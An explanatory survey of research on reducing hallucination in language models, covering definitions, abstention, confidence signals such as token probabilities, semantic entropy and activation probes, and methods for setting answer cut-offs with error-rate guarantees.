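# Abstention and verification methods for reducing hallucination in language and multimodal models

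## What hallucination, abstention and verification mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. There are two broad ways to keep them from reaching a reader. Abstention means that a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Verification means checking a draft answer before the reader sees it, using the same model, another model or outside evidence. Both also apply to multimodal models, which take in images, audio or video as well as text.

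### Why fluent text need not be true

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. After "She was born on", some date will be the most probable continuation, even if her birthday never appeared in the training data.

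The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that text does not label statements as true or false, so the model learns only what fluent language looks like. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but birthdays follow no such patterns. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) derives the same distinction from learning theory, showing that even with error-free training data, facts that lack repeated support in the data lead to unavoidable errors, while regularities such as grammar do not. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all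 wrong.

### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

A hallucination is content that a model states as true but that is false or not supported by the source it was given, such as a text, an image or a recording. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) calls whether the content is true a question of factuality, and whether the source supports it a question of faithfulness. Suppose an article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the FDA rejected the vaccine is unfaithful because it contradicts the article. A summary that correctly names the manufacturer is also unfaithful if the article never names it, even though the information is true. If the article itself is mistaken, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake.

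The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source sentence. In work on summarization, hallucination was still judged against the source. As models grew more capable, researchers began to use the word for factual error in general. Researchers still don't agree on some of the related terms. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source, but "extrinsic" has more than one definition. Liu and colleagues use it for a statement that the source cannot confirm, true or not, while Cossio uses it for a statement at odds with the training data or with reality.

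Liu and colleagues argue that all these usages share one structure but differ in what counts as true. Suppose a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is correct about the real world but is a hallucination when judged against the passage.

Their definition therefore asks an evaluator to fix three things before applying the label:

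- the reference world model W, meaning whatever settles the truth: a document, a database, the current state of a web page;
- the view V, the part of that reference which the model can see;
- the conflict policy P, a rule for which source wins when two disagree.

Together these give a truth function T(x, c), which marks each claim c in the response to an input x as true, false or unknown. A claim is one checkable statement from a longer answer. The response contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed expectations of $2.3 billion, but a model's summary states that the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. The summary contains a hallucination because the comparison with expectations is false, even though the revenue figure is true.

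A figure such as "40% fewer hallucinations" is hard to take at face value. A model can improve at staying within a document and get worse at facts about the world, because these are tested against different references. Open questions are even harder to evaluate, since no complete record of the world exists to check against. Evaluators have to use a substitute, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, and the score measures agreement with that copy.

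The formal test is narrower in one respect than the definition at the head of this part. A claim marked "unknown" does not count against the model, whereas a system that must stay within its documents fails if it adds a detail they do not support. Liu and colleagues would also like to reserve "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world, and to exclude cases where training has pushed an uncertain model to sound sure. Their test cannot separate the two because it evaluates only the claims in the output, so a wrong birthday scores the same whether it came from an error in that internal picture or from an uncertain model's guess.

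Differing definitions also explain an apparent dispute about whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio recounts a proof that for any computable language model there is some computable set of correct answers on which the model must fail. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. They can both be right, because the proof allows exactly one correct output per question and counts everything else as hallucination, including "I don't know". The proof rules out a model that is always right, but not one that never states a falsehood, though such a model might have to decline a great many questions.

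### Reasons to abstain

Abstention means declining to answer, in whole or in part, because the answer may be wrong or the question cannot be answered. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the standard survey of the field, describes a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to partial forms such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 20 datasets, also counts responses that express uncertainty or point out what makes a question unanswerable. Which responses a scorer counts as abstention affects every number that follows.

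A model may have any of three grounds for abstaining.

**The model lacks the knowledge.** Somebody knows the answer, but it is missing from the model. Examples include the birthdays of obscure people and events after the model's training.

**The question has no answer.** More reading would not help, because nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, or the answer depends on personal viewpoint.

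**The question is unclear.** *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which has a single answer only once the user specifies the 2006 film. In a higher-stakes example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but does not mention the dog's weight.

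The useful next step depends on the reason. Missing knowledge calls for a search, a false premise calls for a correction, and the dog's owner needs a follow-up question. A bare "I don't know" would be safe in each case but not very useful.

Published schemes divide these cases somewhat differently. Wen and colleagues use three perspectives (the query, the model's knowledge and human values) and group unanswerable and unclear questions under the query. Kirichenko and colleagues use six scenarios: answer unknown, false premise, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. These categories can overlap. For example, Itai and colleagues test missing knowledge by asking who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, but since nobody could answer that question, it could equally be classed as unanswerable. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) goes further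 and treats every failure to abstain as a reply to a question the user did not ask, an idea most relevant to unclear questions.

The definition above excludes refusals made for policy or safety reasons, although they are often worded like abstentions. *AbstentionBench* excludes them too, but the survey counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how similar the two can look in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. If a user asks for someone's phone number, the model should say "I don't know" if the person is fictional, but refuse on privacy grounds if the person is real and the number is private.

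Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four matched prompts and compared the internal activations of six models. Each set had one prompt for a safety refusal, one for a knowledge refusal, and an answerable version of each. Both types of refusal shifted the activations in broadly the same direction. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The signals specific to each type emerged mainly in the later layers. The models' activations therefore distinguish the two types to some extent, but a test that only counts refusals will confuse them.

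### Scoring a decision to answer or decline

A system can respond to a question with a right answer, a wrong answer, a justified abstention, or an over-abstention. Over-abstention means declining a question that the system would have answered correctly.

| Outcome | What the system did | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Answered correctly | 5 |
| Wrong answer | Answered incorrectly | 1 |
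| Justified abstention | Declined the two unanswerable questions, and one that it would have got wrong | 3 |
| Over-abstention | Declined a question that it would have got right | 1 |

The answer rate, also called coverage, is the share of questions that the system answers: 6 out of 10, or 60%. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions answered:

selective risk = wrong answers / (right answers + wrong answers) = 1/6, or about 17%.

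If the system had answered all ten questions, it would have got six right and four wrong, a risk of 40%. Abstaining prevented three errors but also lost one right answer. Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. A system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other nine is nearly useless, even though its selective risk is zero.

Over-abstention is hard to measure because it depends on what the system would have said. An evaluator can force an answer and check whether it is correct. A common shortcut is to count every answerable question that the system declined, which is how Itai and colleagues define their over-abstention rate. In the example, that gives 2 out of 8, or 25%, even though one of those two abstentions prevented an error.

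Published figures show why the two measures should be reported together. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its 2025 model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but its selective risk is much worse, at about 76% (75/99) compared with about 54% (26/48) for the newer model. Even so, the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

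### Where the two methods act

Wen and colleagues describe a workflow with several places to intervene between a question and a delivered answer. The system first rates how answerable the query is, a(x). It then drafts a response y and rates its confidence in that response, c(x, y), with a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. A third rating, h, covers human values. All the ratings run from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if any of them is 0 and answers if all are 1. For everything in between, the designer has to choose a rule, such as a weighted average or a threshold, and making that choice is most of the practical difficulty.

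The survey also sorts methods by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they apply. It found no work on abstention in pretraining. After pretraining, developers can fine-tune a model on examples of declining, or train it on preferences between answering and declining. Once the model is in use, a method can screen the query, estimate uncertainty from the model's internal states or from repeated samples, or examine the finished output.

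Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, distinguish three ways of handling hallucination: detection finds it in existing output, mitigation repairs or trims the output, and prevention changes the data or training beforehand. Verification covers detection and mitigation. In chain-of-verification, for instance, the model writes and answers questions that test its own draft, then revises the draft.

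Verification can lead to abstention when a check fails. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and who designed it, and the draft answer gives a year and a name. The checker finds a municipal record that confirms the year. If the record names a different engineer, the system can correct the draft. If it names nobody, the system can give the year and tell the user that it could not confirm the designer, which is a partial abstention. If the checker can confirm neither claim, the system can decline to answer. A correction does not change the answer rate and, if it is right, lowers selective risk. Withdrawing an answer lowers the answer rate, so a checker that rejects good drafts adds to over-abstention.

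Wen and colleagues suggest that a model treat declining to answer as a cue to ask the user for more detail or to retrieve more evidence. Without a step like this, the user's problem remains unsolved. Liu and colleagues describe a web agent, a model that operates a browser, whose internal picture of a page omits the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, it may report that it is unsure how to proceed. This avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsubmitted.

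## Signals that an answer may be wrong

A system that abstains on some questions, or checks only some of its drafts, needs a confidence score to select them. Researchers have derived such scores from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, the model's own estimate of how sure it is, agreement among repeated answers, and the model's internal activations. Some of these signals require only the text a chatbot returns, while others require the model's weights, which outside users of most commercial models cannot access.

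### Ranking and calibration

Most studies compare signals by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

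AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration depends on the values themselves, and a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure calibration error, an evaluator groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If a bin holds 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are right, its error is 0.20.

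Developers can often repair calibration by using a set of labelled answers to rescale the scores, but rescaling that preserves the scores' order cannot improve the ranking. The repair may also fail when the mix of questions changes. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) was well calibrated on a test set in which 34.9% of responses contained hallucinations, but its calibration error reached 0.121 on individual tasks. Its F1 score fell to 0.40 on two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of responses. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that contain hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. A cut-off that works in one setting may work badly in another.

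### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal is a by-product of writing the answer. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

log P(s | x) = Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

Longer answers tend to look less probable because their sum includes more token log-probabilities. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. Perplexity, a common variant, is the exponential of the negative of this average, so high perplexity means low confidence.

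Users of a commercial model can compute these scores only if the company's interface returns token probabilities. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found in *From Tokens to Semantics* that GPT-5.4 gave them the probability of the chosen token but not of any alternatives. On a test of finance and law questions, keeping three candidates per token instead of one raised the AUROC of their token-based score from 0.62 to 0.72. Many of these questions depend on a single date, name or amount. In one case, the right answer was December 15, 2022, and the model got only the year wrong.

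Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". How well token probabilities identify wrong answers varies widely between models. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.725 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.570 for Mistral 7B on the same three question sets.

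### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence needs no special access to the model, because the model writes it as a number. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested this signal on eleven models with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each model listed the information it needed to answer a question and rated its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1. The system answered only if the average rating reached a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, the models gave wrong answers to 8.9% of all questions, compared with 13.1% when they reasoned step by step and had to answer.

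The models' confidence scores carry some information, but they bunch near the top of the scale. The models rated themselves at 0.8 or higher on almost 94% of the questions, including many that they got wrong, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the answer rate only from 94.5% to 93.7%. By Şenol's count, about 69% of the abstentions at the 0.9 threshold gave up a right answer. Şenol treats the threshold as a setting to tune and does not claim that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

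A related signal, P(True) (Kadavath et al., 2022), is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" when asked about a proposed answer, so the model does not have to state its confidence as a number. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) uses a version in which the model samples several answers, sees all of them followed by the most probable one, and chooses between "(a) True" and "(b) False". The probability of "a" is the confidence score. The prompt can include up to 20 solved examples, so this version needs some labelled answers as well as access to token probabilities.

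Small models can fail at this task altogether. In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that some models answered "Yes" or "No" to nearly everything, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model put almost all answers in the same class. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size, so results from small models may understate how well it works on large ones.

### Agreement among repeated answers

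Another approach is to ask the same question several times. If the training data strongly supports one answer, the model should keep giving it, whereas guesses should vary. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023), which popularized this idea, samples several responses to a prompt and measures how much they overlap or contradict one another. It needs only the text of the responses, but it requires running the model many times.

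Comparing wording alone can mislead, because two answers may share no words and still mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by counting meanings. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten, with enough randomness for the model's less probable answers to appear.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group if the question was "What is the capital of France?"
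3. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the answers in each group and the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose six of ten sampled answers give one year for the opening of a bridge and four give another. The entropy is then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). It would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if all ten years differed, and 0 if all ten were the same, even if that year were wrong.

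This version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete, needs only the text of the model's answers. Their standard version also weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers, and the two performed similarly. Both versions need a second model to judge which answers match. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 for this, after checking its judgments against people's.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld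 the background passages that accompany some datasets because the models made too few errors with them.

Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. The test counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, including mistakes a model makes consistently, so semantic entropy should score higher on confabulations alone.

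The team also applied the method to longer text. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people, and the team extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the team computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This entropy separated true from false claims better than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

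The grouping step can separate answers that agree. When the models answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and so counted an unimportant difference as uncertainty.

### How well semantic entropy has held up

Later work has raised doubts about how researchers score these methods. Many studies use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, to decide whether an answer is right. *The Illusion of Progress* used GPT-4o mini as the judge instead, and several detectors scored much worse. On one set of Google questions, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral 7B fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy was the steadiest method, with averages of 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.712 for Mistral 7B. However, simple measures based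 on answer length often did as well as the more elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that semantic entropy becomes less effective as models write longer sentences, because it ignores how similar the answers are within a group and how far apart the groups are. It treats two answers that differ in a minor detail as being as different as two that have nothing in common.

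Results on newer models are poor. When Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on seven datasets, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, close to guessing. The datasets were small, with 30 to 200 examples each. They also grouped answers by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of asking a model whether the answers imply each other. Embeddings of two sentences that differ by one digit can be nearly identical, so some contradictory answers probably ended up in the same group. Supporting this explanation, a related measure that uses the degree of similarity without grouping answers scored 0.75 on summaries of invented financial texts, while semantic entropy scored 0.49 on the same samples.

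Coarse grouping may not be the whole explanation. *BEACON* (2026), which describes a rival detector, reports a score of only 0.595 for semantic entropy, even with answers grouped by implication, and 0.579 for its approximations of SelfCheckGPT. Combining 31 features, including semantic entropy, raised the best score to 0.825. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, so these results need independent confirmation. There is good evidence for using semantic entropy to flag errors in short factual answers from small open models, but the evidence for using it alone on current commercial models is weak.

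### Semantic Volume

Li and colleagues do away with groups. Their measure, Semantic Volume, captures how widely a set of texts spreads out in meaning. It converts each text into an embedding, scales every embedding to length 1 and reduces the number of dimensions. The vectors become the columns of a matrix V, and the score is

log det(VᵀV + εI)

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite when some vectors coincide. The determinant of VᵀV is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the vectors. With only two vectors, it equals the squared sine of the angle between them: 0 if they point the same way, 0.75 at 60 degrees and 1 at a right angle. A larger volume means more disagreement.

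Li and colleagues apply the same calculation to questions. Instead of sampling 20 answers, as they do to test a response, they ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 20 expanded or reworded versions of the question. Versions of a clear question should stay close together, while versions of "Who played Spiderman?" may refer to different films. A high volume therefore suggests that the system should ask the user what they meant. The researchers use 100 labelled examples to set the cut-off for both tests.

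On responses from Llama 3.2 1B, Semantic Volume reached an AUROC of 0.797 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, it scored 0.688 against 0.649. Li and colleagues report that it also beat the other methods on five other models of up to 14 billion parameters.

These results depend on ROUGE, since any answer with an overlap score below 0.3 counted as a hallucination. Li and colleagues checked 1,000 random examples by hand and agreed with 95.1% of the labels. ROUGE agreed far less with human judgments in *The Illusion of Progress*, where its agreement score was 0.14, compared with 0.72 for the model acting as judge. But that check used only 200 answers, and the researchers had deliberately included many on which the two measures disagreed. The labels in the Semantic Volume study are probably better than that comparison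 suggests, but a retest with a different judge would help.

The results on questions are much weaker. Semantic Volume rewords a question to look for ambiguity, which barely worked in these tests. It identified ambiguous questions with 58.0% accuracy on one dataset and 55.7% on another. Half of the questions in each were ambiguous, so guessing would give 50%. It also had the highest F1 scores, at 69.1% and 67.6%, but calling every question ambiguous would score 66.7%.

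### Classifiers trained on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones by their hidden states. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, often taken at the last token of the answer, and w and b are values learned from labelled examples. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Probes need access to a model's internals and a supply of answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, they take only one pass through the model.

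Some published scores are close to perfect. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes to detect hallucinations in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Using a single middle layer, the probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000 on four benchmarks, while methods based on repeated sampling scored at most 0.541.

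Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, give a reason to distrust such figures. In four of the six benchmarks they examined, the usual set-up places the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by using differences in phrasing. On one of the four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of word frequencies scored 0.98 without using any model's internal states. Aiersilan's benchmarks include HaluEval and TruthfulQA, another of the four, so phrasing may account for some of the near-perfect results.

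Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested 22 methods on two benchmarks that do not have this flaw. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, probes trained on labelled answers reached 0.91, while methods that learn without labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

The probes in *Grounding Probes*, by contrast, scored between 0.879 and 0.894 on RAGTruth. They read the hidden states of a second model as it processes the finished response, so they also work on text from models whose internals are not accessible. Training set size may explain part of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses and trained on 400 of them, which is very few for a probe with 49,164 inputs.

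Successful probes may also exploit accidental patterns in RAGTruth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that such a pattern explained much of the best performance on this dataset. Differences between RAGTruth's task types cannot fully explain the later result, because the newer probes scored between 0.77 and 0.88 within each type.

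Dubanowska and colleagues also found that every detector they examined performed close to random on data unlike its training data. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a milder decline in their activation classifier. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites more encouraging earlier work, in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred well. Its hypothesis is that a model's activations contain several patterns related to truth, some general and some specific to one subject. A probe trained on a single subject could easily learn a pattern that is useless elsewhere, so developers need to test it on the kind of question it will be used on.

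### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement between samples shows how concentrated a model's probabilities are. When a model has no good information about a person's birthday, it spreads probability over many dates, and ten samples will probably include several of them. But when the training data contains a popular misconception, the model may put nearly all its probability on one wrong answer. Its samples then agree, and the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for a well-known fact. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not help, because they would come from the same distribution.

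Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not cover such errors, and Li and colleagues say the same of Semantic Volume. The omission is serious, as these errors are common:

- In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B produced ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD.
- Pawar and colleagues used the looser test of whether all samples fell into one group of meanings. This happened for between 39% and 99% of the questions on which models hallucinated, depending on the dataset, although their coarse grouping probably inflated the figures.
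- According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning as all 15 further samples. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If this continues, methods based on agreement will miss a growing share of the errors that larger models still make.

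They then compared detectors on the two kinds of error, using four models and two datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each method.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that repeat in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the dataset it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
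| Probe, tested on a different dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost directly from its definition. A repeated error has an entropy of about 0, so right answers can only tie with it or look less certain. The results for the other signals are more informative because their definitions don't guarantee low scores. Token probability did little better than chance. The probes did best, but they also lost accuracy.

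Some repeated errors come from misleading patterns in the training data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* examines cases such as a link between surnames and nationalities, which can lead a model to state the wrong nationality with confidence. These errors persisted in larger models and after training to refuse. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also be highly certain of a wrong answer even when tests show that they have the right knowledge. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "delusions" for wrong answers with unusually high confidence, and reports that they tend to persist when the model sees evidence against them.

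Combining signals catches some of these errors. Pawar and colleagues found that when all samples agreed, token-based uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations than for right answers on six of seven datasets. However, between 21% and 56% of these unanimous hallucinations had lower uncertainty than a typical right answer. A classifier that used both token probabilities and agreement was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needed labelled examples from the same kind of task.

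Tan and colleagues had more success with a second model, because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The team gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. For probes tested on familiar data, this raised detection performance on self-consistent errors from a range of 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In one test on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, with the much larger Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the weighting that worked best on validation data relied entirely on the larger model's probe.

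## Turning a signal into a decision to answer or abstain

A confidence score ranks answers from more to less trustworthy. To act on the ranking, a system needs a cut-off below which it declines to answer. The right cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and less than 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

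p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining only when its expected score is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The system should therefore answer only if its chance of being right, p, exceeds t.

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). A designer can also set t from the harm a wrong answer does. If that harm is c times the good a right answer does, then t = c/(1 + c), so harm nine times as large requires 90% confidence. If wrong answers carry no penalty, t is 0 and guessing is always better than abstaining. Tests that count only right answers create this incentive.

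This rule descends from the reject option, which C. K. Chow introduced in 1957 for character-recognition machines. The option let a machine decline to identify a character that it would probably misread. Şenol places abstention by language models in the same tradition.

To apply the rule directly, a system needs a value for p. One way to get it, described in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, is to train the model to state well-calibrated probabilities and to abstain when they fall below a threshold chosen by the user. Most confidence scores are not probabilities, however. To convert a semantic entropy of 0.67 into a chance of being right, someone has to check how often answers with that score are right.

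### Selective risk against answer rate

In a hypothetical set of ten answers, sorted from most to least confident, the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. A cut-off that accepts only the top four has an answer rate of 40% and a selective risk of 0. Accepting five raises the risk to 1/5, or 20%. Accepting seven lowers it to 1/7, or about 14%, because the two extra answers are right. Accepting all ten raises it to 30%.

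Plotting selective risk against answer rate for every possible cut-off produces a curve, and changing the cut-off only moves the system along it. Reducing errors at the same answer rate requires a better model or a signal that ranks the model's answers better.

Şenol's method of averaging a model's confidence in each piece of information that a question requires, called Chain-of-Self-Questioning, shows what such a curve looks like in practice. These are the averages for eleven models on TruthfulQA:

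| Cut-off | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step reasoning, forced answer) | 100% | 13.1% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 11.2% |
| 0.9 | 87.6% | 10.3% |

The curve is short and fairly flat. At the 0.9 cut-off, wrong answers made up 8.9% of all questions, but declining the same number of questions at random would have reduced them to about 11.5%. The rest of the improvement came from choosing which questions to decline, and perhaps from better answers, since the method also gives the model the accepted information before it answers.

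About 69% of the abstentions gave up a right answer, so declining these questions as a group is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good (0.69/0.31).

Şenol also tested two variations. One averages only the information the model marks as critical, and the other adds minimum confidence levels and a check for contradictions. At the 0.9 cut-off, both had a selective risk of 10.4%, with answer rates of 88.6% and 86.5%, so the choice among the three versions makes little difference.

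The same 0.9 cut-off produced a very different error rate on 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Five models answered 83.0% of the questions and got 33.0% of those wrong, which was still better than the 41.2% they got wrong when forced to answer. On TruthfulQA, eight of the eleven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when they answered directly. Models of such different sizes rarely score so similarly, so the absolute TruthfulQA scores need confirmation.

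### Bounding the error rate

A developer may want to promise that no more than 5% of delivered answers will be wrong. Labelled questions can show which cut-off achieves this on a sample, but the sample may have been lucky. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for luck with a procedure they call CIC, short for confidence-interval-based calibration:

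1. Set aside questions with known answers that resemble those users will ask. This is the calibration set. Run the model on it, and record the score of each answer and whether the answer is right.
2. For each candidate cut-off, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted answers, using a method that gives too low a bound in at most, say, 5% of samples.
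4. Choose the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound at or below the target. If no cut-off qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

Suppose 100 answers pass a cut-off and two of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but a system with a higher true rate could produce the same result by chance. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which two or fewer errors would occur in only 5% of samples. Here it is about 6%, so this cut-off would meet a 10% target but not a 5% one.

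Hoeffding's bound is easier to calculate. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, it gives about 14% in the same example, which exceeds even the 10% target. The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter because it uses the exact probabilities for counts of right and wrong answers.

Strict error-rate targets require many labelled answers even when the system makes no mistakes. At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate falls below 5% only after 59 accepted answers with no errors, and below 1% only after 299.

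### Trying many cut-offs

The 5% chance of failure applies to a single cut-off fixed in advance. A developer who tries 20 cut-offs and picks the most permissive one that passes has 20 chances of finding one that passes by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance that at least one bound was too low could reach 64%. The actual chance is lower because the cut-offs share most of their data, but it can still exceed 5%.

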